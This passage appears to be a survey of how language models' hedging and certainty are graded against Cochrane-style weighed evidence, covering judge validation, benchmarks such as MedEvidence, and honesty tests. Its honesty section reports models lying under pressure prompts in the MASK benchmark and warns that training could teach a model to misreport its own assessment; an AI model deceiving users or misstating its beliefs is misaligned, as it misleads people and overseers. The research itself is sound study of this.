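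Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting documents by reliability. If the meta-analysis had a weight of 1 and each web page 0.02, the ratio would fall to 0.18 / 1.18, or about 0.15. But someone would have to justify those weights, which is much of what GRADE raters already do. In a small trial, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b assess the documents' trustworthiness before answering again, and its accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

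ConflictScore also does little to discourage constant hedging. Every document could support an answer that says only "sources disagree about this", giving it a perfect score of 0 even when nearly all the good evidence is on one side. Test makers can use ConflictScore to find answers that ignore a disagreement, but they need a certainty level to judge whether an answer describes the disagreement fairly.

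### How people and models read hedge words

Readers differ widely in how they understand hedges. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express uncertainty, people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or, among equally common events, when its consequences are severe. "May cause death" could therefore sound more likely than "may cause a rash", although a GRADE rater would use "may" for both if the certainty was low.

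Other words have clearer meanings. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined human ratings of 115 expressions from earlier studies. On average, people put "likely" at about 66%, "very likely" at 85% and "almost certain" at 92%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its scale for hedges from a meta-analysis of 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

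Graders can use such scales to place words that GRADE's guidance doesn't mention. For example, "almost certainly" belongs between "probably" and a plain statement. But they shouldn't convert the percentages directly into certainty levels, because a GRADE rating is not a probability.

Models assign most of these words probabilities close to those people give. When Petridis and colleagues had 19 models assign probabilities to 11 expressions, the average answers followed the same order as the human ones. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. Models also gave somewhat higher probabilities than people did to both positive words such as "likely" and negative ones such as "unlikely".

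That test used words on their own. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same hedge when they believe the statement that contains it. People do this too, but much less. A judge model that believes a vaccine works might therefore rate "it may work" as more confident than the same words about a treatment it doubts. To avoid this, a test maker can replace the names so that the judge rates only "X may reduce Y".

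A model may also use a hedge differently from how people read it. Duan and colleagues fitted a number to each of GPT-4o's hedges based on how often the answers containing it were correct. On a set of science questions, "very likely" got 0.36, compared with 0.85 for human readers. The exact figures look unreliable, since "likely" got 0 and three quite different phrases all got 0.355, perhaps because some phrases were rare. Still, GPT-4o's wording was clearly a poor guide for readers who took it at face value.

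Assigning one number to each hedging word also hides disagreement between readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instead describes a hedged statement by a spread of readings, with a mean and a measure of how closely readers agree. Three small models, each asked three times, stand in for the readers. A test maker could use the same idea to find wordings that readers would place at two different certainty levels, then accept either level or send the answer to a person.

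A simpler solution is to put the scale in the question, telling the model to state high-certainty findings plainly and to use "probably", "may" or "very uncertain" for the other levels. A wrong word then reflects a misjudgement of the evidence rather than a different idea of what the word means. This doesn't show how the model hedges when ordinary users ask, so it is worth running some questions without the scale too.

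### Checking the grader

Judge models can mark down correct answers only because they express doubt, so a test maker has to check the judge before trusting its scores. Researchers usually compare its ratings of hedges with human ratings. In *MetaFaith* (2025), the best combination of judge and instructions correlated at 0.665 with people's ratings of individual hedges. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave Gemini-2.5-Flash examples of how people rate hedges and reported a correlation of 0.884 for short answers. These figures come from different checks, but they suggest that a good judge with good examples can come close to human ratings.

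A judge can correlate perfectly with people and still put many answers at the wrong level, for example if it reads every hedge as 20 points more confident than they do. Besides correlation, the test maker should therefore check how often the judge and people choose the same level, and whether the judge tends to read hedges as more confident or less confident than people do.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, suggest another check. They make small edits to a statement and see whether the judge's verdict changes when it should. Invariance is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits that change it. Both are necessary because a judge that gives every statement the same verdict has perfect invariance but no sensitivity.

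Seven judge models assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. With the judges' thresholds set to keep invariance at or above 0.90, invariance averaged 0.945 but sensitivity averaged only 0.319. The judges detected when a claim covered more cases, such as all river basins instead of one, more reliably than when it lost a "may" or gained a "consistently". Sensitivity to these two kinds of change differed by 0.121, and all seven judges showed the same pattern.

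This is worrying for a test of hedging, which depends on noticing exactly those words. But the judges had a harder task than the grader does. The grader only has to find the hedge and look up its level. It doesn't have to decide whether a claim goes too far, because the label already records the certainty of the evidence. Liu and Cohan used a small model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, to extract hedges from sentences. In 300 hand-checked samples, it found every hedge that people had marked, and 97% of those it reported were correct.

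A test maker can build a similar check from GRADE's wording.

| Original | Edited version | What the grader should do |
|---|---|---|
| "X probably reduces falls" | "X likely reduces falls" | Keep the level at moderate |
| "X probably reduces falls" | "Falls are probably rarer with X" | Keep the level at moderate |
| "X probably reduces falls" | "X reduces falls" | Change the level to high |
| "X may reduce falls" | "X probably reduces falls" | Change the level from low to moderate |
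| "X probably reduces falls in women over 80" | "X probably reduces falls in adults" | Keep the level, but flag the wrong population |

The check should also include badly formatted answers and answers that ignore the question. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to rate how much uncertainty 80 models expressed in their answers. The judge tended to rate answers as very uncertain when they didn't follow the instructions, even if they contained no hedge. Many of those answers were also wrong, so some small models seemed good at signalling their errors when they had only failed to follow the required format. A grader should put such answers in a separate category and give them no certainty level.

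## What weighed evidence can show about honesty

Suppose a model writes that waiving fees for cataract surgery increases uptake. Cochrane's reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as low, so a grader that uses their rating will find the wording two levels too strong. But the grader can't tell whether the model misjudged the evidence or knew it was weak and overstated it anyway, and only the second is dishonest. Better reviews and more raters wouldn't help, because honesty depends on what the model believes, which a rating of the evidence doesn't measure.

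### Two kinds of uncertainty

"It may increase uptake" can mean that the studies leave the question open, or that the model doesn't know what they found. In the first case, the model can be quite sure that the evidence is weak, and reading more reviews won't remove its doubt about uptake. In the second, reading one review could settle the matter. The table gives an honest answer for each combination of evidence strength and model knowledge.

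| | The model knows the evidence | The model doesn't know the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence: do clot-dissolving drugs reduce deaths after a heart attack? | "Yes, they do." | "I think so, but I don't know how good the evidence is." |
| Weak evidence: does free cataract surgery increase uptake? | "It may, but the evidence is limited." | "I think so, but I don't know how good the evidence is." |

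The answers on the right are identical because a model that hasn't learned the evidence can't identify which claim has better support. If a grader reads "I think so" as "probably", the answer is one level too weak for the drugs and one level too strong for the surgery, even though the model was equally honest in both cases.

A tester who can't inspect a model's internal activity can give it the review and ask the question again. If the evidence is strong, a model that was merely ignorant should now say plainly that it is strong. If the evidence is weak, the model should still express doubt and be able to give a reason, such as a wide confidence interval.

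### How an honesty test works

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy. A model that knows more facts will score better on such tests even if it is no more honest. Their own test, MASK, compares what a model says under pressure to deceive with what it says without that pressure.

They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept as true. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. For the test, a belief is an answer that the model gives consistently under neutral questioning. The procedure has four steps:

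1. The testers choose a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
2. They give the model a "pressure prompt", which sets honesty against some other goal, for example in a press statement.
3. They ask about the proposition neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
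4. A judge model works out which version of the proposition each reply asserts, and a program compares the pressured statement with the belief. A mismatch counts as a lie.

The last step doesn't involve the correct answer, which is used only for a separate accuracy score that compares the belief with the truth.

MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK's prompts. Some push the model to deny a well-known fact or a fact in its instructions, or to stand by an earlier falsehood. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a false draft or write disinformation.

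Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4%. When they later asked GPT-4o whether it had told the truth, its replies matched the test's verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

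Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The lower honesty may come partly from the method, because larger models answer the neutral questions more consistently, and the test can't detect lies from a model without a consistent belief. Still, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises another experiment with MASK's design, which also found that larger models and stronger reasoning did not guarantee honesty.

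### What newer tests have added

Several tests from 2026 check more carefully what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to each question when the model has no incentive to lie, and drops the questions it gets wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) also keeps only questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Its main set has about 5,000 samples, from 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. The paper warns that a role-play prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie.

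A model's firm tone is poor evidence that it believes its answer. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) distinguishes a model's belief that an answer is true from its commitment, or confidence in defending it. When three models gave deceptive answers after instructions to state falsehoods, their average belief ranged from 0.050 to 0.115 across models and datasets, while their average commitment ranged from 0.212 to 0.521. To measure belief, a tester therefore has to ask whether the claim is true rather than how firmly the model would defend it, which may give a higher number.

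A low lie rate doesn't prove that a model is honest. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) used MASK examples to test training methods meant to reduce deception. One method halved the rate of lies under persona pressure in two reasoning models. A variant also produced low rates in one of them, QwQ, but because the model often failed to answer the question. In 32% of cases under pressure, it never finished its reasoning, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had made up. The paper also classes writing disinformation on request as harm rather than deception, since the model isn't deceiving the user who asked for it. MASK counts it as lying because the text could deceive other readers.

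### Where certainty levels help

MASK leaves out widely debated questions, and its judge treats non-committal statements as taking no clear position. This is reasonable for the poverty rate but would cause problems for the cataract question. Suppose a model says "it may increase uptake" when asked neutrally and "studies have proved that it increases uptake" in a press statement. If the judge treats "may" as non-committal, there is no belief for the press statement to contradict, so MASK misses the overstatement. If later trials show that free surgery does increase uptake, a true-or-false label would even mark the press statement as correct.

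A tester can avoid this by using the certainty of the evidence as the proposition. The model's neutral answer is then "low", which contradicts the "high" implied by its press statement. This also protects the honest model that writes "may" in the press statement. The judge has no reason to call it evasive, because "may" now counts as a definite position that matches the model's belief.

Let the four levels run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). If *S* is the level that the pressured statement expresses, *B* the level that the model gives when asked neutrally and *T* the level in the label, then

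*S* − *T* = (*S* − *B*) + (*B* − *T*)

The left side is the error that a factuality test measures. The first term on the right is the part due to the model saying something other than what it believes, and the second is the part due to its misjudging the evidence. The cataract evidence has *T* = 2.

| Neutral rating | Statement under pressure | *S* − *T* | *S* − *B* | *B* − *T* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
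| Low | "It may increase uptake" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Honest and right |
| Low | "It increases uptake" | +2 | +2 | 0 | Overstates its belief |
| High | "It increases uptake" | +2 | 0 | +2 | Honest but mistaken |
| High | "It may increase uptake" | 0 | −2 | +2 | Understates its belief |

A factuality test gives the second and third models the same mark, although one overstated the evidence and the other made a sincere mistake. It gives the last model full marks for a hedge the model didn't believe. The levels are only ranks, so the size of a gap is a rough guide, but whether *S* − *B* is zero matters.

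The label *T* doesn't appear in *S* − *B*, so disagreement among raters doesn't affect the honesty comparison. If the reviewers should have rated the cataract evidence as moderate, the third model's mistake becomes smaller, but the second model has still overstated what it believed. The label's main use is to separate a lie from a mistake. As in the newer tests, a tester can keep only the claims for which the model's neutral rating matches the label, and then look for stronger wording under pressure.

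Some of MASK's examples put facts in the instructions, which suggests a design that doesn't need the neutral questions. The tester puts the review's finding and its low rating in the instructions, then asks for a leaflet that will persuade people to have the surgery. A model that writes "proven to increase uptake" has been told about the low rating, but it might have reasons to think the reviewers were too cautious. The tester should ask whether it does before calling the sentence a lie.

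### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should also approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

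The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). It ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

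When the evidence is weak, "it may increase uptake, on limited evidence" is a confident right answer, because "may" describes the strength of the evidence rather than the model's uncertainty about it. A hedged right answer would be "I think the evidence is limited, but I'm not sure." This ranking therefore does not favour "it increases uptake" over "it may increase uptake" in such cases.

OpenAI's list of reasons for uncertainty includes gaps in the model's knowledge and questions that inherently have no definitive answer, such as what would have happened if history had gone differently. Weak evidence about a treatment doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the treatment has some definite effect, but a model that had read every study would still be unsure what it is. OpenAI handles a similar case well in one of its examples. Asked how many species of large animals died out in the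 last ice age, a model may answer that estimates suggest 100 to 150, but it shouldn't give an exact figure like 127.

The 2025 text also covers misleading omissions, which MASK doesn't measure. A model breaks the default rule against lying if it deliberately leaves out a known weakness in the evidence and the omission would materially change the user's understanding. Explicit instructions can override this default, so a tester has to check that the pressure prompt doesn't permit the falsehood.

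On disputed topics, OpenAI asks models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. In the 1980s, textbooks disagreed with pooled trials about clot-dissolving drugs, and a model that followed acceptance would have agreed with the textbooks.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as an attempt to teach the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. The constitution states that Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and that seeking the truth may require disagreeing with experts.

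The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet fully meet that aim. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well models follow the Spec.

### Would such labels teach deference?

A critic could object that grading against Cochrane reviews teaches models to repeat what official bodies say. For example, the reviewers rated the evidence for the cholera vaccine Dukoral as high certainty without explaining why its two trials differed so much. A model that read the trials and answered "moderate" would lose marks despite having a good argument. If a developer rewarded agreement with the label during training, the model could learn to write "high" while still rating the evidence as moderate when asked neutrally, so training meant to improve calibration would have taught it to misreport its own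 assessment.

Grading against any reference answer requires a model to defer to something, and a single-source label requires it to defer to one study or web page. A good review at least gives its trials, its numbers and its reasons for each rating, so a model can dispute a particular step. The test maker can also ask the model to give the reviewers' rating and its own rating separately. A model could then answer that the reviewers rated the Dukoral evidence as high but that the gap between the trials suggests a moderate rating. An auditor can check that argument, as in the audit-then-score procedure, and correct the label if the argument is sound.

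A tester can also directly measure how much a model defers to Cochrane's ratings. Suppose the tester shows a model the studies behind 100 findings, along with Cochrane's rating for each, but secretly changes 20 of the ratings by two levels. A model that agrees with 95% of the real ratings and 90% of the altered ones is mostly copying. A model that agrees with 85% of the real ratings and 20% of the altered ones has probably weighed the studies, even though it matched fewer of the real ratings.

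The reply works better for testing than for training. A tester can report *S* − *B* and *B* − *T* side by side and leave readers to judge a model that disagrees with the reviewers. A training reward is usually a single number, and if it depends only on matching the label, a model gains nothing by being right before the reviewers are. Developers who train on such labels therefore need a separate reward for saying what the model believes, and a way to credit disagreement that turns out to be justified.

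## How models have done against weighed evidence

Models usually report the direction of an effect correctly when they can find a current systematic review. They do worse when they have to weigh the studies themselves, and they often express the wrong degree of certainty even after reading the review. The tests behind these findings use different tasks and scoring rules, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

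### Weighing the studies behind a review

For MedEvidence, Polzak and colleagues gave models the studies behind a Cochrane conclusion and asked whether an outcome was higher with one treatment than with another. The possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data", and a model got credit only for the right answer.

The set has 284 questions from 100 reviews. DeepSeek V3 scored highest of 24 models, answering 62.4% correctly (interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 60.4%. These were leading models in early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Polzak and colleagues added a 25th model and a comparison with clinicians who had limited time when they published the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The best clinician beat every model but scored below 75%, so a doctor who reads the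 studies quickly will often disagree with the reviewers.

Models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". Even the better models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". One question asked whether daily testing in schools led to more covid-19 infections than ten days of isolation. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All 24 models got this question wrong. DeepSeek V3 had the full text of the trial but answered "no difference", relying on the result for symptomatic infections when the question was about all infections. Some of the confusion may come from the labels, which count findings of no significant difference as "no difference".

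DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when all the studies agreed with the review and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues measured agreement by having DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time, and they counted a study as agreeing if that answer matched the review. The model could therefore already answer the first group of questions from any one of the studies. To get a question in the second group right, it had to combine the studies or doubt them, because no single study had led it to the right answer.

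Some questions require pooling the results of several trials. For example, three trials compared two ways for untrained bystanders to give CPR, and none found a significant difference in survival. The pooled result favoured continuous chest compressions, with a risk ratio of 1.21 (interval 1.01 to 1.46). A model answered "no difference" because none of the three results was significant, which is the same mistake people make when they count significant trials instead of pooling them.

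Polzak and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told models to summarise each study's design and assign it a level of evidence. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%, and models still did worse on less certain evidence. But the prompt's table ranked evidence mainly by type of study, like the older hierarchies, so the result doesn't show how a model would do if it worked through GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating.

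Extra medical training didn't help, and models with more than 70 billion parameters did little better than 70-billion-parameter models. The annotators used only reviews that included at most 12 studies, all with available abstracts, so we can conclude little from the test about larger bodies of evidence.

### Newer models that search for evidence

More recent tests let models find the evidence themselves. Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, had models search the web and write a paragraph that answers a Cochrane review's question. A language model then split the paragraph and the reviewers' own conclusion into single facts and compared them:

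Precision = share of the answer's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that the review contradicts)

Recall = share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the answer covers

The F1 score combines the two as SimpleQA's does. Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it covers half of the reviewers' conclusion, its F1 score is 0.52.

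The main test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. When Jung and colleagues blocked access to Cochrane reviews, the best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. With access it scored 0.508. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 without access, so models have improved, but the reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs and found that 18 contained errors in combining the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" findings or inventing effect sizes.

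They also tested services that people already use for health questions, this time without blocking anything. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384, and OpenEvidence, a medical service popular with American clinicians, scored 0.522. At least one fact contradicted the review in 56% of AI Overview's answers and 51% of OpenEvidence's.

These scores aren't error rates, because a true fact that the review doesn't mention lowers precision, just as a true detail missing from a reference answer can count as a hallucination. Two doctors who judged a sample of facts agreed on only 69% of the precision labels. The F1 score also combines certainty with everything else in the answer, so it can't show how often a model overstates the evidence.

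*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) scores certainty separately. The test has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, searched two medical databases and answered each question three times. A judge model then checked each answer's direction of effect, effect size, GRADE level, wording and several other points.

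The models found the review in 83% to 87% of runs, and their average scores ranged from 0.839 to 0.895. They got the direction wrong or left it out in only 3% to 7% of runs. The most common fault was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence, found in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. Of the answers with this fault, 78% were worded too strongly. For example, some said a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the certainty was low, but the GRADE wording guidance calls for "may result in little to no difference" in that case.

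| Certainty of the evidence | Runs that lost the point for wording |
|---|---|
| High | 10% |
| Moderate | 29% |
| Low | 48% |
| Very low | 5% |

In 92% of the runs that lost this point, the model had named an acceptable GRADE level elsewhere in the answer but didn't use it when describing the effect. A reader who skips the line about certainty will get too strong an impression of the effect.

This problem barely lowers the overall score, because wording is worth only 1 point out of 10 to 12. An answer that gets only the wording wrong still scores at least 0.90. The check on the GRADE level is also lenient, because it accepts an answer one level too high or too low. Always answering "moderate" would pass it on 55 of the 65 questions (85%). The models passed in 96% to 98% of runs, mostly after finding a review that states the level.

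Gumus then hid the reviews and limited the search to studies that the reviewers could have found. Average scores fell to between 0.320 and 0.570, partly because 43 of 160 runs reached the message limit without an answer. The errors in certainty also changed direction. An AI assistant examined 17 failed answers and found that 10 gave a certainty level below the review's and 2 claimed too much. A low certainty rating may be reasonable, since a model that has read a few abstracts has weaker evidence than reviewers who pooled every trial.

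Gumus wrote the scoring criteria alone, and physicians have not finished reviewing them. The study included no commercial models. The result on wording still seems fairly solid, because two judge models found the fault at similar rates, the first in 26.3% of answers and the second in 27.7%.

### Can a model's activations show the strength of evidence?

A model's internal computations might reflect that a claim has weak support even when its answer doesn't say so. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) looked for this in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple classifier to predict a claim's evidence grade, from very low to high, using activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads the claim. The data included 20,611 graded clinical claims, 3,093 of which were held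 out to test the classifier.

The classifiers had a moderate median AUROC of 71.8. Like the C-index that Gartlehner and colleagues used, AUROC measures how often a score puts a pair in the right order. On the scale used here, guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. Each pair has one claim with a given grade and one with any other grade, and Tayebi Arasteh averaged the results over the four grades.

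Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to state each claim's grade. The median model was right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, while the classifiers were right about 47% of the time. A program that always answered "low" would score 48.5% and beat the typical classifier, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims have that grade. The comparison leaves out six models that gave nearly all claims the same grade or didn't follow the format, so it would also have left out a model that always answered "low", despite its high score.

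The rankings are better evidence of a difference between the classifiers and the models. The classifiers' scores had a median correlation of 0.34 with the grades, while the models' stated grades had a correlation of about zero.

However, Tayebi Arasteh found that the signal came largely from vocabulary. A classifier that counted only words and short strings of letters reached an AUROC of 78.9, better than the activations, and adding the activations made it worse. Classifiers trained on claims from two grading systems also scored only 52.0 on claims from the third, which is close to guessing. If the activations represented how well studies support a claim, changing the grading system should have mattered much less.

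The grades are another problem. About 96% of the graded claims come from single trials, which Tayebi Arasteh graded moderate, low or very low using an automatic risk-of-bias score. These grades don't rate a whole body of evidence, and a model given one sentence about a trial has little chance of guessing its grade. Of the 513 claims graded "high", 396 are false, nearly all of them about medical practices that later trials overturned. The "high" grade reflects how strong the evidence once seemed, so a model that answered "low" because of the reversal would be marked wrong.

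Neither the stated grades nor the activations therefore show whether these models have learned GRADE ratings. A tester also couldn't yet use such a classifier to find out a model's internal assessment of the evidence, because the classifier might only be detecting how the claim is phrased.

### Probabilities for biological hypotheses

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) use a test called EDB-Bio, in which a model estimates the probability that a specific experiment supports a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model is given up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result of the experiment in question. That result provides a yes-or-no outcome, so the researchers can use the Brier score and don't have to turn the evidence into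 a grade. The 96,000 examples cover drug effects on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

Half of the hypotheses are true by design, so answering 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that. They could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, with AUROCs of 75.2 and 73.7 on a 0-to-100 scale, but their probabilities were too low overall. A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score. For example, a model that gave every true hypothesis 30% and every false one 10% would rank them perfectly, but its average score would be (0.49 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.25.

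Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence. Part of it may come from the balanced design, because the original data were not balanced and a scientist might reasonably expect most drugs to have no effect on most genes. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

The same models also reacted too strongly to individual results. Igoe and colleagues measured this with a slope, β, which relates the change in a model's odds to the change that the outcomes justified:

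Justified change in odds = (model's change in odds)^β

A β of 1 is ideal, and a lower β means the model overreacts to new evidence. The open model Qwen3 had a β of 0.13 when it answered without written reasoning. Suppose one new result moves Qwen3's probability for a claim from 50% to 91%, which multiplies the odds by 10. The result justified multiplying the odds by only 10^0.13, or about 1.35, which gives 57%. The two commercial models also overreacted, but less.

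Training helped a lot. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward a model for reporting the probability it actually assigns. All three versions beat the constant answer in every domain, and the best had a Brier score of 0.177. When the researchers trained a model on two domains and tested it on the third, it still gave a sensible range of probabilities but ranked the hypotheses poorly. The sensible range may not mean much, since half the hypotheses in each domain were true. The evidence also consists of short, uniform summaries, so the task leaves out much of what makes real studies hard to judge.

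### When documents disagree

Models can also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. They measured each model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The calibration error in the table is the average gap between this confidence and the model's accuracy. Both columns are averages over the six models.

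| What the model saw | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| The correct document | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| The incorrect document | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Both, with the correct one first | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Both, with the incorrect one first | 71.4% | 0.168 |

Changing the order of the same two documents lowered accuracy by 11 points and changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. No rule for weighing evidence could justify this effect of order. Conflicting documents didn't always make the models less confident. When Han and colleagues put the correct document before an incorrect one, four of the six models became more confident on average.

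Polzak and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when they shuffled the studies in MedEvidence. This is compatible with the result from Han and colleagues, because a random shuffle can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right without changing the total. Polzak and colleagues also ran this check only on the best models, while Han and colleagues used models that had 4 to 14 billion parameters and could answer only "yes" or "no". A test maker can find out whether order matters for a given model by asking each question twice, the second time with the documents in reverse order.

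In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), Zhang, Ma and colleagues let models write full answers to 3,602 questions about how one gene, drug or disease affects another. Each question comes with two to four abstracts. On 780 of the questions, the abstracts disagree and nothing in them explains why. The researchers' reference answer still picks one main conclusion, and a model has to commit to the same one.

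Even when models were told what kind of question they faced and how to handle it, agreement on these 780 questions ranged from 4.1% to 33.9% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, with GPT-6.1 Terra at 19.1%. On questions where the abstracts were compatible, all eight models scored above 83%. Extra guidance improved the form of the answers to the disputed questions but raised agreement by less than one point. Instructions to hedge had similarly little effect on ConflictScore.

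A judge model classified the 5,376 failed answers to disputed questions, and 69% of them had no preferred conclusion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an "entrenched" bias toward hedging. They may be right about some questions, such as those where a randomised trial contradicts preliminary findings. But the reference answers have no certainty level, so the score doesn't show whether a hedge was evasive or justified. One question is about the effect of the heart hormone ANP on the kidney enzyme renin. Some rat studies report stimulation and others inhibition, and the reference answer is inhibition. GRADE raters might well consider this evidence very uncertain. A neutral summary of both sides would fail here, although Cattan and colleagues expect such a summary when research findings conflict.

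The method for choosing reference answers was also less rigorous than a systematic review. A program proposed a conclusion, giving original studies slightly more weight than reviews, and two experts had to confirm it from the abstracts. They kept a disputed question only if one side was clearly better supported. The stronger models often committed to an answer but chose a different conclusion that one of the abstracts supported. Such answers account for 42% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's failures, and some may be defensible. GPT-6.1 Terra also ran with its reasoning switched off and Gemini with very little reasoning, so both might do better in normal use.

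### Overconfident or underconfident?

Some of these studies describe models as too sure, while others describe them as too hesitant.

| Study | What the model had to provide | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Polzak and colleagues | One of five classes | Choosing a definite class when the effect is uncertain |
| Han and colleagues | "Yes" or "no" | High confidence in wrong answers after reading an incorrect document |
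| Gumus, review available | A written answer and a GRADE level | Wording that is too strong |
| Gumus, review hidden | A written answer and a GRADE level | A GRADE level that is too low |
| Igoe and colleagues | A probability | A probability of being true that is too low |
| Zhang and colleagues | A written answer with one main conclusion | No main conclusion |

Part of the clash comes from how the word "underconfident" is used. Igoe and colleagues would call a model underconfident if it gave 10% to a hypothesis with an even chance of being true, but that model is also far too sure that the hypothesis is false. Its expected Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50%. Their finding is therefore about pessimism more than caution, and it is compatible with overconfidence elsewhere.

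The answer format explains more of it. Suppose a model thinks a drug probably helps but considers the trials weak. In MedEvidence it has to choose between "lower", which leaves out its doubt, and "uncertain effect", which leaves out the direction. If it chooses "lower" and the reviewers chose "uncertain effect", it looks overconfident. With the same opinion, it looks too hesitant if it tells Zhang and colleagues' grader that the studies conflict and the answer isn't settled.

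The models also differ in age and size, and nobody has run one set of models on all of these tasks. But differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because the models Gumus tested made both kinds of error. They worded findings too strongly when they could read the review, and more often rated the evidence too low when they couldn't. Telling a model to hedge more, or to hedge less, would probably fix one problem and worsen the other.

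### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies scored the same answers against both single-source and weighed-evidence labels. The invented example with models A, B and C showed that the choice of label can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens with real models and questions. If the two nearly always produce the same ranking, a test maker who only wants to know which model is best can use the cheaper single-source labels.

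Much of the material for such a comparison already exists. MedEvidence lists the individual studies behind each question as well as the review's conclusion. A researcher could take one label from the largest trial and another from the review, with its certainty level, and grade every model's answers against both. The models would have to answer in sentences, because the five classes can't express "probably" or "may". Gumus has released most of the models' written answers, so someone could also rescore those against a single trial from each review.

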